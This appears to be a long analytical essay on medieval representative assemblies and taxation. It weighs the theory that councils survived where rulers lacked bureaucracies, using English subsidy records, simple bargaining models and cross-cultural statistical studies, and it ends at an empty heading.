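# Why medieval representative assemblies survived where rulers lacked bureaucracies

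## What medieval assemblies were and why rulers called them

Medieval representative assemblies were meetings at which the kings and princes of Latin Europe consulted the nobles, clergy and towns of their lands, or asked them for money. The earliest date from the late twelfth century, and by 1500 most of the larger European states had one. They were called parliament in England, the Cortes in Castile, the Estates General in France, and diets (in German, *Landtage*) in the principalities of the Holy Roman Empire. The English parliament became a modern legislature, but the French Estates General did not meet between 1615 and 1789. By the eighteenth century many German princes taxed and legislated without their diets' consent, a form of rule that historians call absolutism.

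One explanation for the difference starts with taxation. Rulers with a bureaucracy, meaning officials they chose, paid and could dismiss, could send them to find out what people owned and take a share of it. Rulers without one had to rely on people who already had standing in their own districts, and who could ask for something in return. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, the political scientist Stasavage (2020) applies this reasoning well beyond Europe. He treats the European assemblies as one type of council, meaning a body that shares in governing and whose members do not hold their places at the ruler's whim.

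### Who sat in them

The English parliament grew out of the king's great council, which bishops, abbots, earls and barons attended in person after receiving individual summonses. In 1254 the government also called knights from the counties to discuss a tax, and in 1265 Simon de Montfort, a rebel baron who then controlled the king, added burgesses from the towns. By the second quarter of the fourteenth century these "commons" came to every parliament, normally two knights from each county and two burgesses from each borough.

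In Spain, townsmen attended the court of Alfonso IX of León as early as 1188. Castile, which shared a king with León from 1230, had a Cortes of prelates, nobles and town representatives by the mid-thirteenth century. The towns became the most important group in the Cortes because nobles and clergy were largely exempt from the taxes it discussed. By the late fifteenth century, only seventeen or eighteen towns sent representatives.

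In 1302 Philip IV of France called clergy, nobles and townsmen together to get their backing in a quarrel with the pope, rather than to raise a tax. The German territorial diets came later, mostly in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Prelates, knights and towns usually sat in them, and in a few places, such as Tyrol, peasants did too. These legally recognised orders were called "estates", and the word also came to mean their assembly.

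None of these assemblies represented most of the people who lived under them. Women, servants and the great majority of peasants had no say, and from 1430 an English county voter needed freehold land worth forty shillings a year. "Consent" here therefore means the consent of people with property or privileges. Stasavage calls government with councils "early democracy", but he acknowledges that some councils included only a small elite.

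A community could send its representative with a mandate, which bound him to its instructions, or with full powers to commit it to whatever the meeting decided. Rulers who wanted money much preferred full powers. According to *Assessors and Collectors of Taxation*, a study of the Essex knights who did this work, Edward I's lawyers worded the summons with great care so that the assent of the men who came would bind those who stayed at home.

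### Ordinary revenue and the cost of war

Medieval kings needed nobody's agreement to collect income from their own lands, mines, tolls and feudal rights, which historians call demesne revenue. *The Medieval Fiscal Revolution* (2025) describes the kingdoms that lived on this income as "domain states" and dates their end to the early fourteenth century, by which time taxation of the whole realm had become the crown's main source of revenue. By about 1350, England, France and Castile had workable tax systems, with fairly high taxes and fairly broad consent to them.

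War forced the change, because demesne income was modest and slow to grow, and a campaign could use it up in a season. *Taxation under the early Tudors 1485–1547* (Schofield, 2004) describes the doctrine that had developed around this problem by the later fifteenth century. The king was supposed to live "of his own", as the phrase went, using his "ordinary" revenue to cover the household, officials' salaries, the guarding of the borders and ideally minor emergencies. That revenue could not cover a war. Since the king had a duty to defend the realm, his subjects had a matching duty to help him pay for it, through grants that the laity made in parliament and the clergy made in their own meeting, convocation. In practice, all but three of parliament's grants to Henry VII and Henry VIII came during a war or when one was about to start.

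That evidence is late, and kings did sometimes raise money without consent. But an episode Schofield recounts suggests that a grant in parliament had practical value to the crown and was not just a formality. In October 1496 a great council, an assembly of notables that was not a full parliament, granted Henry VII £120,000. Contemporaries did not think this gave sufficient authority to levy the money, and four months later the king had a parliament make the grant again.

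Assemblies always dealt with more than taxation. Boucoyannis, in Broadstreet's *Medieval Institutions*, finds that at most a third of English and French meetings before 1350 concerned it, and argues that justice mattered more.

### One tax, from summons to treasury

The standard English tax of the later Middle Ages was a "lay subsidy" called the fifteenth and tenth. At first, Parliament granted the king an actual fraction of the value of everyone's movable goods, such as crops and animals. In 1332 the fraction was a tenth in towns and on royal demesne and a fifteenth everywhere else. Each new grant required a new valuation of each person's goods.

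In 1334 the Exchequer, the king's finance department, gave this up. Victoria County History's *Fifteenths and tenths, 1334* (1959) describes the change in Wiltshire. The collectors negotiated a lump sum with each town and each vill, the smallest unit of taxation and roughly a village. The Exchequer required only that the sum at least match what the place had paid in 1332, and the inhabitants could divide it among themselves as they liked. Salisbury, which had paid £74 6s. 1d. in 1332, agreed to £75 0s. 2d., while the hamlet of Tytherley owed three shillings. The Wiltshire tax roll, which had run to 33 skins of parchment in 1327, shrank to a list of about 540 places with no personal names.

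From then on a fifteenth and tenth went roughly as follows. The king summoned a parliament and explained his need, usually a war. Those present then granted the tax in groups. The collection *Edward III* prints a statute of 1340 (for a different tax, a ninth) in which the prelates, earls, barons and commons grant every ninth sheaf, fleece and lamb, while the citizens and burgesses grant a ninth of their goods. The Exchequer then appointed very few chief collectors for each county or part of a county. In 1348 there were two for the whole of Northamptonshire and two for Lindsey, the northern part of Lincolnshire.

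The chief collectors named deputies in the villages, and the deputies dealt with the taxpayers. We mostly can't see how a village set each household's share, because the rolls no longer record it. *Taxation and communities in late medieval England* (Dyer 2012) investigates how villages and towns organised the work after the government handed it to them. Kent is the exception, since its rolls went on listing individuals, and *The Kent Lay Subsidy Roll of 1334/5* (Hanley and Chalklin) compares two lists from the small community of Newenden. In 1334 eleven people there shared a charge of £1 13s. 11d. In 1338 the charge was a shilling higher and twelve people shared it, nine of them the same as before. Although the three newcomers' payments exactly covered the extra shilling and the shares of the two who had gone, the other nine people's shares all changed. Two of them paid more, one by as much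 as 3s. 2d., and seven paid less. Somebody had evidently reassessed what each neighbour was worth, though the king gained nothing by it. Hanley and Chalklin also count about 6,000 more taxpayers across Kent in 1338 than in the earlier rolls, many of them with very small sums to pay, which suggests that the tax was reaching poorer people, few of whom can have had any say in choosing a member of parliament.

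When someone refused to pay, the deputy seized goods. University of Houston's *Tax Collection*, a list of cases from the royal courts, gives an example from Great Steeping in Lincolnshire, which owed £4 16s. 8d. in 1348. The village's deputy, John son of Robert, listed Henry Moriel as owing 4s. 7d. of this. When Moriel would not pay, John took two oxen worth forty shillings, almost nine times the debt, and Moriel sued him. Money that was paid went to the chief collectors and then to the Exchequer, which split a notched stick, called a tally, and gave the collectors half as a receipt, as The National Archives' *Glossary* explains.

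Hardly anyone in this chain lived on a royal salary. The Exchequer had a permanent staff, but the collectors were local landowners doing an occasional and unpopular duty. The king could punish them by seizing their property. In 1303 the sheriff of Essex reported that the estates of three collectors were already in royal hands because their accounts were late. Some collectors did receive money. A Yorkshire jury accused John Frere of Doncaster of taking ten marks a year (£6 13s. 4d.) from the king for his work, charging every town for its receipt, and paying no tax himself for six years. No wage for a village deputy appears in any of the Houston cases. If each of Wiltshire's 540 places had just one deputy, several hundred men did the king's work there under a handful of appointees.

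The arrangement was cheap, but it froze the tax. The quotas of 1334 hardly changed, and some villages were still paying them in the 1620s, less a discount that dated from the 1470s. As the Victoria County History points out, fixed quotas favoured the king where people had become poorer, as they had in many places after the Black Death. But the Exchequer had stopped finding out what people owned, so when the country grew richer again, revenue from the fifteenth and tenth could not rise with it.

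### What local elites could supply

Local people helped the king raise taxes in several ways, which arguments about assemblies often treat as one. Assessment means finding out what each person or place can pay. It is the hardest to do from a distance, because subjects know what they produce and the ruler does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Collection is the more mechanical job of going round for the money and carrying it to the treasury. Enforcement means seizing property, such as oxen, from neighbours who do not pay, and then continuing to live in the same village as them. This could be dangerous. William de Sibford, who was collecting the tenth in Northampton in April 1346, complained that a taxpayer and two companions had beaten him so badly that he feared for his life.

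Elites also supplied rulers with armed men, lent them money, and sat as judges in their own counties. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato write that Europe's feudal rulers had neither a central tax bureaucracy nor a central army, so they gave away rights of government in exchange for help raising revenue and troops.

These distinctions matter because a ruler could replace each service in a different way. Paid officials could assess and collect taxes, but they could not supply cavalry or loans. A king might hire mercenaries as cavalry and borrow from bankers. Edward I borrowed from the Frescobaldi, an Italian banking firm, and authorised at least one collector to pay the money he collected directly to them. An assembly might therefore survive the arrival of tax officials if its members still had soldiers or credit that the ruler wanted.

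In England, the men who granted a tax and the men who levied it came from the same class but were mostly different people. Of sixteen knights whom the crown appointed to collect taxes in Essex between 1275 and 1306, only two had sat in the parliament that granted the tax they collected. Parliament gave the king authority, and perhaps goodwill, but the local knowledge came from people further down who had not been at Westminster.

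### The claim, and what would count against it

The argument about bureaucracy comes in two versions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue that rulers were more likely to begin governing with a council where information asymmetries made it harder for them to extract revenue.

The version about survival is that an existing assembly was more likely to keep meeting, and to keep a real power to refuse taxes, where the ruler still needed local elites to assess and collect them than where paid officials could do that work. In economists' terms, officials were a substitute for the assembly. Survival has to mean more than legal existence, because otherwise the Estates General would count as surviving through the 174 years when it never met.

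France and England show why the origin of assemblies and their survival need separate explanations. Both countries had assemblies by the early fourteenth century, so whatever explains their origin was present in both. Harriss, in *War and the emergence of the English parliament, 1297-1360*, notes that the Hundred Years' War then led both kings to make similar demands on their subjects. The resulting taxes gave parliament a central place in English politics, but in France they strengthened local autonomy at first and absolute monarchy later.

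If assemblies survived because rulers lacked bureaucracies, they should have weakened after rulers acquired officials, and should have done so more often than assemblies in otherwise similar countries where local elites kept control of the tax rolls. Rulers without officials who tried to tax without consent should have collected little or met resistance they could not overcome. Evidence against the claim would be that assemblies usually faded while rulers still had almost no officials, or that they lasted best under the crowns with the strongest administrations. Some historians think England fits this last pattern.

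Stasavage can reply with the sequencing argument that bureaucracy undermines assemblies when it comes first but can coexist with them when they are already established. This may well be true, but it also makes his claim easier to defend against counterexamples, since any case of a strong assembly alongside a strong bureaucracy can be explained by saying that the assembly came first. Testing the argument requires dating the assembly and the bureaucracy without looking at the outcome.

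Even a clear correlation between having many officials and having no assembly would not prove that the officials caused the assembly's end. A prince who had already broken his estates by force, or who had found some other income, could then use the money to hire officials.

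## The theory of why a ruler without officials shares power

A link between the rise of officials and the decline of assemblies is easier to believe if a ruler has a reason to want one in place of the other. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage argue that either can help him learn what his subjects produce.

### Guessing what people can pay

Their argument involves a ruler who wants revenue and a better-informed population that produces it. Stasavage explains in his book that a ruler who asks for too little gives up revenue. If he asks for too much, people may revolt or move away.

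A ruler who has difficulty seeing what people produce can guess, or he can turn to a council or to officials. Since councils and officials both address this problem, it might lead to a council in one country and to officials in another.

Many rulers could not have hired useful officials at any price. According to Stasavage, officials needed writing to communicate across distances, geometry to survey fields, and enough knowledge of soils to tax fertile land more heavily. Irrigation, terracing and other kinds of intensive farming also made the landscape more regular and so easier for an outsider to assess. A ruler who governed through officials also had to pay armed men to back them up.

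Stasavage also emphasizes how much each side needed the other. A ruler who was short of revenue or soldiers would concede more, and so would one whose subjects could easily leave. He notes that biologists find a similar pattern in ants, birds and wasps, whose groups tend to be less hierarchical when members can easily leave.

### One district, with numbers

Ahmed and Stasavage illustrate their argument with a formal model. The example here is separate and much simpler. Suppose a district's taxable surplus is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. People in the district know which kind of year it is, but the ruler can't tell.

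The ruler can safely demand 40, which the district can always pay. If he demands 100, he gets it in good years, but in bad years he collects nothing and the trouble that follows costs him 30. If good and bad years are equally likely, demanding 100 brings in an average of half of 100 minus half of 30, or 35, so he does better demanding 40.

Officials who reported the true surplus would let the ruler take 100 in good years and 40 in bad ones, an average of 70. If they cost him *c* a year, he is left with 70 − *c*, which is more than the 40 he gets without them when *c* is below 30. To persuade him to deal with it instead, an assembly must offer at least the larger of 40 and 70 − *c*. The district can therefore keep, on average, at most the smaller of 30 and *c*.

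| Cost of officials (*c*) | What the ruler gets by using officials | Least the assembly must offer | Most the district can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A fall in the cost of officials, *c*, hurts the district even if the ruler hires none. If *c* falls from 30 to 10, the assembly may go on meeting, but the ruler can now credibly threaten to do without it, and the most the district can keep also falls from 30 to 10. The assembly can still offer him a saving as long as officials cost anything. A historian who counted only the assembly's meetings would miss most of this change. Anything that lowers *c* would weaken the district in this way, whether a land survey or, today, an AI system that can read accounts.

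### What an honest official costs

So far the officials in the example have been honest, but real officials can lie about things their ruler doesn't know. An official who finds a surplus of 100 can report 40 and keep 60 for himself.

Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) model this problem in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*. A farmer works land that the state controls, and the harvest is large only if the season is good and he works hard. The state sees the harvest but not the effort, so after a small harvest it can't be sure if the farmer was unlucky or idle. It also gets a signal about the season, such as the height of the Nile flood. The signal is right with probability *q*, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1. The state can pay a bonus for a large harvest. It can also evict a farmer whose harvest was small when the signal indicated a good season, although replacing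 him is expensive.

When the signal is poor, the state doesn't threaten eviction, because it would keep evicting farmers who had worked hard. It relies on the bonus alone, which must equal the cost of the farmer's effort divided by the chance of a good season. In the model's numerical example, the average harvest is 1, effort costs 0.1 and four seasons in five are good, so the bonus is 0.125. Once the signal's accuracy, *q*, passes a threshold, about 0.84 in this example according to the model's formulas, the state adds the threat of eviction and pays a smaller bonus. With a perfect signal, the farmer's earnings beyond subsistence and the cost of effort fall from 0.10 to 0.03 of an average harvest, and the state takes the difference.

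Mayshar and his co-authors then place a governor between the farmers and a king. In a good year the governor can report a bad year's takings and hide the rest. The king can pay him a bonus for reporting a good year, and can dismiss him for reporting a bad one when the king's own information suggests otherwise. If that information is poor, dismissal is no use to the king, and the governor keeps his office and a larger share of the revenue.

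They apply this to the ancient Near East. On this account, Egypt's kings kept their governors under control because they could judge conditions in the provinces for themselves. In southern Mesopotamia, a nearby city could judge the fields but a distant capital could not, and the cities resisted repeated attempts to unite them. The Egyptian case is less certain than the algebra, because few details of ancient tenancy survive and historians often fill the gap with evidence from much later periods.

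In the illustration, this reasoning gives a value for *c*. If nobody can check the official, the ruler has to let him keep 60 in every good year to keep him honest. This costs an average of 30 a year before any salary, so the official is worth nothing to the ruler. If the ruler instead has an even chance of discovering the fraud and taking the money back, lying in a good year brings the official only 30 on average. A bonus of 30 in good years is then enough, and the average yearly cost falls to 15. The cost of officials therefore depends heavily on what the ruler can find out without them.

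This makes the number of officials a poor measure of a ruler's strength, and historians of China disagree on this point. Mayshar and colleagues cite Ma (2011), who credits imperial China's long success to appointed officials who rotated between posts and so never gained the local knowledge that would have made them independent. They also cite Sng (2014), who thinks the empire was too large for the central government to supervise its officials. In Sng's account, officials used their power to extort money, and the central government kept taxes low for fear of revolt.

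This is in some tension with Ahmed and Stasavage. If production is hard to see, a ruler has more to gain from officials who can measure it, but he also has more trouble controlling them. Rulers may therefore have found it hardest to replace a council with officials where they most wanted to.

### What an assembly has to offer

Without an assembly, a ruler whose officials cost 30 or more (the top row of the table) would demand 40 every year. The district would keep 60 in good years and nothing in bad ones, an average of 30, which is the same as it could keep by bargaining. An assembly would make neither side better off, so the ruler's ignorance can't by itself explain why he would call one.

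One answer is that the cautious demand may not satisfy the ruler. If a failed demand cost him less than 20, rather than 30, he would do better to gamble on 100 every year, and both sides would gain from an agreement that avoided the failures. War could have a similar effect, because a king who will lose a campaign unless he raises another 20 may not consider 40 safe.

The ruler could also offer the district something other than money in exchange for the information. Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments in need of revenue may defer to taxpayers' wishes about policy to make them more willing to pay. The rise of parliaments in western Europe prompted their model. In the illustration, suppose the ruler can settle a grievance, perhaps about his courts. Settling it would cost him 8 and be worth 20 to the district. He agrees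 to do so in any year when the district admits to a good harvest and pays 54. He then ends the year with 46 instead of 40. The district ends it with 46 in goods and a remedy worth 20, a total of 66, instead of the 60 it would have kept by saying nothing.

Bates and Lien add that citizens can get a better bargain the more easily they can move their assets. A merchant can ship cloth or silver abroad, but nobody can move land. If the district's people could put everything above 50 out of the ruler's reach, even perfect officials who cost nothing would raise only 50 in good years and 40 in bad ones, for an average of 45. That is just 5 more than he could get by guessing. People with movable wealth can therefore bargain even with a ruler who knows exactly what they own.

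Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) drew attention to the cost of collecting taxes, which is lower when taxpayers think the tax is fair and expect others to pay too. Consent could then save the ruler money even if it gave him no new information. *Organizing a Kingdom* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2024) groups Levi's book with works in which assemblies discipline rulers.

### Why a council would tell the truth

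In a good year, the district has a reason to plead poverty, pay 40 and keep 60. The bargain over the grievance removes that reason because the remedy is worth more to the district than the extra 14 in tax. But the ruler would need a new such concession every good year, and few kings can have had enough to offer.

Officials can make an assembly more honest. Suppose that each inspection costs 20, and that the ruler sends inspectors only when the assembly claims a bad year. A false claim gains the district nothing, because the inspectors will find the 100 and take it. Inspections then happen only in years that really are bad, so they cost an average of 10 a year instead of the 20 that yearly inspections would cost, and the ruler has another 10 to keep or share. Officials and the assembly are complements here, since each makes the other more useful. The arrangement is weak because the ruler has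 to keep paying for inspections that always confirm the assembly's claim.

A ruler can also listen to people whose interests differ. In the model of Angelucci and colleagues, the ruler can't govern through officials and relies on landowners and town merchants to run their own districts. In the main version, the ruler uses an assembly to inform his subjects, rather than to learn from them. He knows something they don't, such as how serious a foreign threat is. He could tell only the landowners and leave them to inform the towns. But once the towns govern themselves, landowners have a reason to distort the message, for instance by exaggerating the danger of war to keep merchants from trading abroad. The ruler therefore summons the towns and tells them himself. In an extension of the model, this contact also gives him a more accurate picture of conditions in the towns.

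This works less well for taxation, because landowners and merchants can both gain by pleading poverty. But if the total is fixed and the only dispute is over who pays it, each person gains by pointing out what the others own. The people of Newenden were in this position when they shared out their charge, but the king did not learn from it whether they could have paid more.

### Why the ruler keeps asking

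In the illustration, the ruler has to keep consulting the council because he can't predict next year's harvest from this year's. But some wealth changes slowly, and a ruler who has learned about it once could write it down and send the members home until the record needed updating. In England, parliament was still granting fifteenths and tenths long after the quotas of 1334 had settled what each village owed, so the crown didn't need members to supply that information. A theory based on information alone has difficulty explaining what the king gained from parliament by then, since it was mostly not information of this kind.

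The ruler could also cheat by taking all 100 once the district has admitted to a good harvest. Mayshar and colleagues face the same problem in their model and answer it informally by appealing to reputation. Their ruler is patient and deals repeatedly with many people, who will stop believing in his rewards and threats if even one of them is cheated.

In the example, the ruler would have to be very patient to keep the bargain. By taking 100 instead of the 46 he is due, he gains 54 at once. If the district never again admits to a good year, he loses an average of 3 in every later year. He does better by cheating unless he values next year's money at about 95 per cent or more of this year's. Mayshar and colleagues assume a figure of 75 per cent for their farmers, to fit an ancient interest rate of one-third on loans of grain. A ruler as impatient as that would cheat.

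Suppose twenty districts have the same bargain and all withdraw if the ruler cheats one. He would lose 60 a year, and would keep his word even if he valued next year's money at only half of this year's. This is a reason to have an assembly rather than twenty private agreements, since the districts have to hear about the cheating and respond together. Angelucci and colleagues attribute a similar idea to Myerson (2008), in which an assembly makes the ruler's promises more credible by exposing him to collective punishment. The threat of joint withdrawal protects any one district from being singled out, but it gives much less protection against a ruler who cheats all twenty in the same good year, because his immediate gain grows with the number of districts he cheats.

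Some scholars treat promise-breaking and opacity as rival explanations. An earlier version of *The Origins of Political Institutions* had the subtitle "Time Inconsistency Vs. Opacity". Time inconsistency is the economists' term for a ruler's temptation to break a promise once it has served its purpose, and opacity means that he can't see what people produce. In the example, the two work together. Opacity gives the ruler a reason to bargain for information, and whether anyone will provide it depends on whether they trust him to keep his side of the bargain.

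### Bailiffs, soldiers and lenders

Even a ruler who knew everything about his subjects could need their cooperation to enforce taxes, raise troops and borrow money, and this need also affects whether he should hire officials. Suppose officials assess the district correctly but can collect only 60 per cent of what it owes, because nobody local will help them seize a neighbour's oxen. Their average yield drops from 70 to 42, and the ruler should hire them only if they cost less than 2.

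It is less clear that a ruler's need for local help in collecting taxes explains why he would share power with an assembly. Village deputies and most of the Essex knights could delay a tax without having sat in the parliament that granted it, and a ruler might have bought off the collectors one at a time. To explain why he bargained with an assembly, the theory has to rely on the advantages of a joint agreement, such as promises that are harder to break and authority that binds people who did not attend.

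Soldiers make a bigger difference. If the assembly's members also bring troops worth 15 to the ruler, the assembly can offer him 15 less in money in every row of the table. Even when officials cost the ruler nothing, the district keeps 15, and the assembly is no longer redundant. This protection could weaken over time, however, because, as Stasavage points out, a bureaucracy could enforce conscription, allowing a ruler to fill his army without giving anyone political rights.

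Loans depend on whether lenders trust the ruler to repay, and accurate tax rolls can't establish that trust. Angelucci and colleagues count North and Weingast's 1989 article on seventeenth-century England among the works in which an assembly disciplines the ruler. An assembly that can make him repay could become more valuable as he borrows more, however good his officials are.

### What the theory predicts

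Ahmed and Stasavage say in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* that their mechanism implies no lock-in, so an early council need not lead to democracy centuries later. They expect councils to change when technology makes production easier to observe or when a ruler builds a bureaucracy. Councils should therefore be more common where production is hard to judge and less common where rulers have officials. Worldwide samples can test this prediction.

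If the theory is right, then within any one country an assembly's terms should get worse before it stops meeting. It should win fewer concessions for each grant, or agree to taxes that last longer. A ruler whose administration collapsed, or whose officials became impossible to check, should have to offer the assembly better terms again.

Assemblies should survive longest where their members had something officials couldn't replace, such as troops or credit. Merchant towns should bargain better than equally rich landowners, because merchants could move their wealth.

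In the simple example, it makes no difference whether the assembly or the officials came first. A long-established assembly should lose power like any other when officials become cheaper. In his sequencing argument, Stasavage expects otherwise because rulers and people can build the bureaucracy jointly where democratic practices come first. If he is right, the assemblies that survived alongside strong administrations should have had some control over the officials, for instance by appointing them, paying them or auditing their accounts.

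In Angelucci and colleagues' model, by contrast, a ruler summons a town to the assembly because the town governs itself and the ruler has to coordinate with it. Evidence that rulers with many reliable officials summoned self-governing towns as readily as rulers with none would favour this explanation over the one about missing bureaucracies.

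## Councils and officials compared across the world

To test whether councils were more common where production was hard to judge, Ahmed and Stasavage used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database of 186 societies that the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White introduced in 1969. The sample includes foraging bands, kingdoms and empires. Researchers have since coded many features of each society, from its main crops to its political organisation, which makes the societies comparable.

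A society counted as having a council if one existed in its local communities or at the centre. About 60 per cent of the 158 societies in the main comparison qualified. The Huron of northeastern North America had councils at both levels, and in 1636 a French missionary likened the central one to France's Estates General. Across the whole sample, Stasavage finds local councils in slightly more than half of the societies and central ones in only a third. Much of this evidence is therefore about village meetings, which bore little resemblance to medieval parliaments.

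### Patchy land

Ahmed and Stasavage used variation in land quality to measure how hard production was to judge. Their data came from two economists, Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, who had divided the globe into cells about ten kilometres across and calculated the most calories that crops could yield in each one without irrigation or fertiliser. Ahmed and Stasavage's "caloric variability" is the standard deviation of this figure across nine cells. Where it is high, good land lies next to bad, so an official who has seen one district can easily misjudge its neighbours.

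They used potential yields because actual harvests depend on how people farm, and that may depend in turn on how their rulers treat them.

Higher average land quality made a central government more likely, but it helps little in predicting whether the ruler shared power. In Stasavage's figures, 40 per cent of societies on land with above-median potential had a central government, against a quarter of those on poorer land. Councils were only a little more common on good land (66 per cent against 55).

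Caloric variability is a better predictor of whether a society had a council. In Ahmed and Stasavage's baseline estimate, a society with ten times the variability of another was roughly 15 percentage points more likely to have one (the estimate is 0.064 on a nearly logarithmic scale). The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the link is modest, and variability, region and the other geographical controls together account for only about a tenth of the differences between societies.

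The link between patchy land and councils could also have nothing to do with taxation. People on patchy land might trade more, or share food as insurance against a bad harvest, and a council might exist to organise this. Ahmed and Stasavage found no sign that patchier land went with more trade. Their estimate also stayed at about 0.07 when they allowed for food scarcity or food sharing, though they could do this for only about 75 societies.

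Stasavage finds a similar pattern in a second database, the anthropologist Joseph Jorgensen's record of the customs of 172 Native American groups in western North America. About half of the groups had councils. Among those that farmed, councils were more common where the land was more variable.

Jorgensen's records also fit the idea that rulers had to consult people who could easily move away. About three-quarters of groups with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile had councils. The proportion fell as density rose, and above 25 people per square mile no groups had them. Councils were also less common among the most thinly settled groups, perhaps because it was hard to get everyone together.

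### Where rulers had officials

To examine the role of bureaucracy, Stasavage divides the worldwide sample by whether rulers had officials, meaning subordinates they had chosen from outside their own families. About a third of the societies had them.

Among societies without officials, those with councils had considerably more variable land than those without councils. Among societies with officials, the difference almost disappears. Officials needed writing for their records, and variable land is likewise associated with councils only in societies without writing.

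We would expect this if officials could replace councils as a way of finding out what people produced. Once a ruler had officials, uneven land quality no longer gave him a special reason to consult anyone.

This result concerns only the link between land and councils, however. A ruler with officials might have kept a council for some other reason, such as access to its members' soldiers. Stasavage finds that societies with writing were just as likely to have councils as societies without it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that officials could replace one of a council's functions, but it doesn't show that officials got rid of councils.

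If a third of the main sample had officials, that is only about fifty societies, few enough that a modest link could easily go unnoticed. Nearly all of them also had some authority above the local community, so an apparent effect of officials could partly be an effect of living in a larger and more complicated society.

### New crops after 1492

Stasavage uses the movement of crops between continents after 1492 to answer the objection that a ruler could find out once how much his land yields and then stop consulting anyone.

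When maize and potatoes reached the Old World and wheat reached the Americas, land that had been nearly useless could feed people, and old knowledge about which districts could pay taxes went out of date. Ahmed and Stasavage calculated how much the new crops changed caloric variability around each society and found that councils were more likely where it rose more. The estimates range from 0.029 to 0.037, about half the size of the main estimate.

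This is probably their best evidence that the link is more than a coincidence. Local politics had no influence over which plants existed on the other side of an ocean, whereas hills and rivers might affect both farming and politics. Still, the database describes each society at only one date, so the test compares societies that the exchange affected differently and can't follow a single ruler who starts consulting people after potatoes arrive. It also relies on what the land could have grown, whether or not anybody planted it.

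### How firm the numbers are

Several results in Ahmed and Stasavage's appendix should make us more cautious, including a set on crops. Some scholars think the type of crop shaped early government, because grain is easy to store and so easy for a ruler to take. If people on patchy land also tended to grow particular crops, the crops could explain the link. The appendix therefore repeats the main estimate with controls for what people grew.

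| Controls, besides geography | Estimate | Standard error | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.064 | 0.022 | 158 |
| Region and major staple | 0.052 | 0.025 | 156 |
| Region and principal crop | 0.052 | 0.032 | 128 |
| Major staple and principal crop, without region | 0.054 | 0.035 | 126 |

With controls for principal crop, the estimate does not shrink much, but it is no longer statistically significant, mostly because the standard error grows. This is partly because thirty societies drop out of the comparison. I would not call this a refutation, but a finding that depends on whether those societies are included is not very secure.

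The link also varies a lot by region. It is strong in the eastern Americas (0.255), Mesoamerica and the Andes (0.203), and far southern South America (0.232). In Africa it is slightly below zero. For the "Middle Old World", the closest match to Europe on the list, the estimate is 0.084 with a standard error of 0.056, so we can't be confident there is any link. Some variation is consistent with the theory, in which patchy land matters only if people can credibly threaten to revolt or leave. For medieval Europe, though, the statistics offer less support than the worldwide average suggests.

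Centralised societies were about 33 percentage points more likely to have a council than other societies. This is surprising because Stasavage's book associates councils with small communities and weak states. The definitions may partly explain the result. A society appears to count as centralised even if its government stopped at the local community, which would leave only societies with hardly any government in the other group. Those societies would have few councils because they had few institutions of any kind. A village council is also enough to qualify, so a society whose king consulted nobody would still count as having a council if its villages held meetings. Either way, the result does not support a simple story in which councils disappear as states form.

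In a paper presented to a 2025 conference panel reappraising *Origins of Early Democracy*, Federica Carugati of King's College London raised a broader problem with the measure. She objected that "democracy" in this research means only the presence of a council, and proposed to retest the argument with a new dataset of communities that governed themselves collectively, from the fourth millennium BCE to the twentieth century.

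Her objection matters even more for a theory about parliaments, because the database treats a council that could refuse a tax the same as one whose advice the king ignored. Stasavage's partial answer is that council members who knew more than the ruler could have real influence without a formal veto. This is reasonable, but it means the database doesn't record the most important thing about a council.

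### Rulers with money of their own

In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues tried to measure in more detail how power worked. They studied 31 political units, four of them at more than one date, for a total of 40 cases.

Many of the societies left few or no texts, so the researchers relied heavily on buildings. They asked whether the palace was more than five times the size of an average house, whether rulers made decisions in a palace or a council hall, whether inscriptions glorified a dynasty, and whether ordinary people had a large open space to gather in. They used 27 such indicators to give each case an autocracy score between 0 and 6. Athens, with its council house, was among the more collective cases, while the Maya city of Tikal, with its throne rooms, was among the more autocratic.

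They then compared the scores with other features of each society. The table gives the share of the variation in autocracy that each feature accounts for on its own.

| Feature | Share of variation | Cases | More of it goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| External financing | 54% | 40 | More autocracy |
| Merit-based bureaucracy | 53% | 31 | Less autocracy |
| Levels of hierarchy | 17% | 35 | More autocracy |
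| Population | 11% | 40 | More autocracy |
| Time since farming began | 5% | 39 | No clear link |

"External" financing means income a ruler could control without taking it from the general population. Its indicators are royal estates, slave or forced labour, mines, and long-distance trade routes. Apart from the forced labour, this is very close to demesne revenue. Feinman and colleagues favour an explanation that would also be familiar to a medieval taxpayer, which is that a ruler with his own income has little reason to share power and his subjects have little to bargain with.

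This supports the idea that rulers conceded power when they needed other people's money. It also suggests that officials were only one way to avoid bargaining, and that income from something like a silver mine might have worked just as well.

Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers defined the scores. Evidence of a powerful ruler raises the autocracy score and evidence of royal estates raises the external financing score, and a society with an obvious king is likely to produce both kinds of evidence. The sample is also small and far from random. The researchers chose cases they knew well and coded them themselves, and seven of the 40 are Rome at different dates. Stasavage is one of the researchers, so the study isn't an independent check on his earlier work.

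The result for bureaucracy at first looks worse for the argument that officials let rulers do without councils, because better bureaucracies are associated with less autocracy.

The answer depends on what "merit-based" means on this scale. Officials score highly if they earned their positions and rules protected them from the ruler's whims, and poorly if the ruler picked them and could treat them as he liked. The officials who threaten a council in Stasavage's theory are the ruler's own men, so many of them would score poorly. Feinman and colleagues give the example of Rome, where loyal aristocrats appointed by the emperor replaced the elected officials of the Republic.

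So the two findings can both be true, but they make it hard to say that bureaucracy in itself is bad for assemblies. It seems to matter a great deal whether officials answer to the ruler alone.

### What emperors, caliphs and kings could collect

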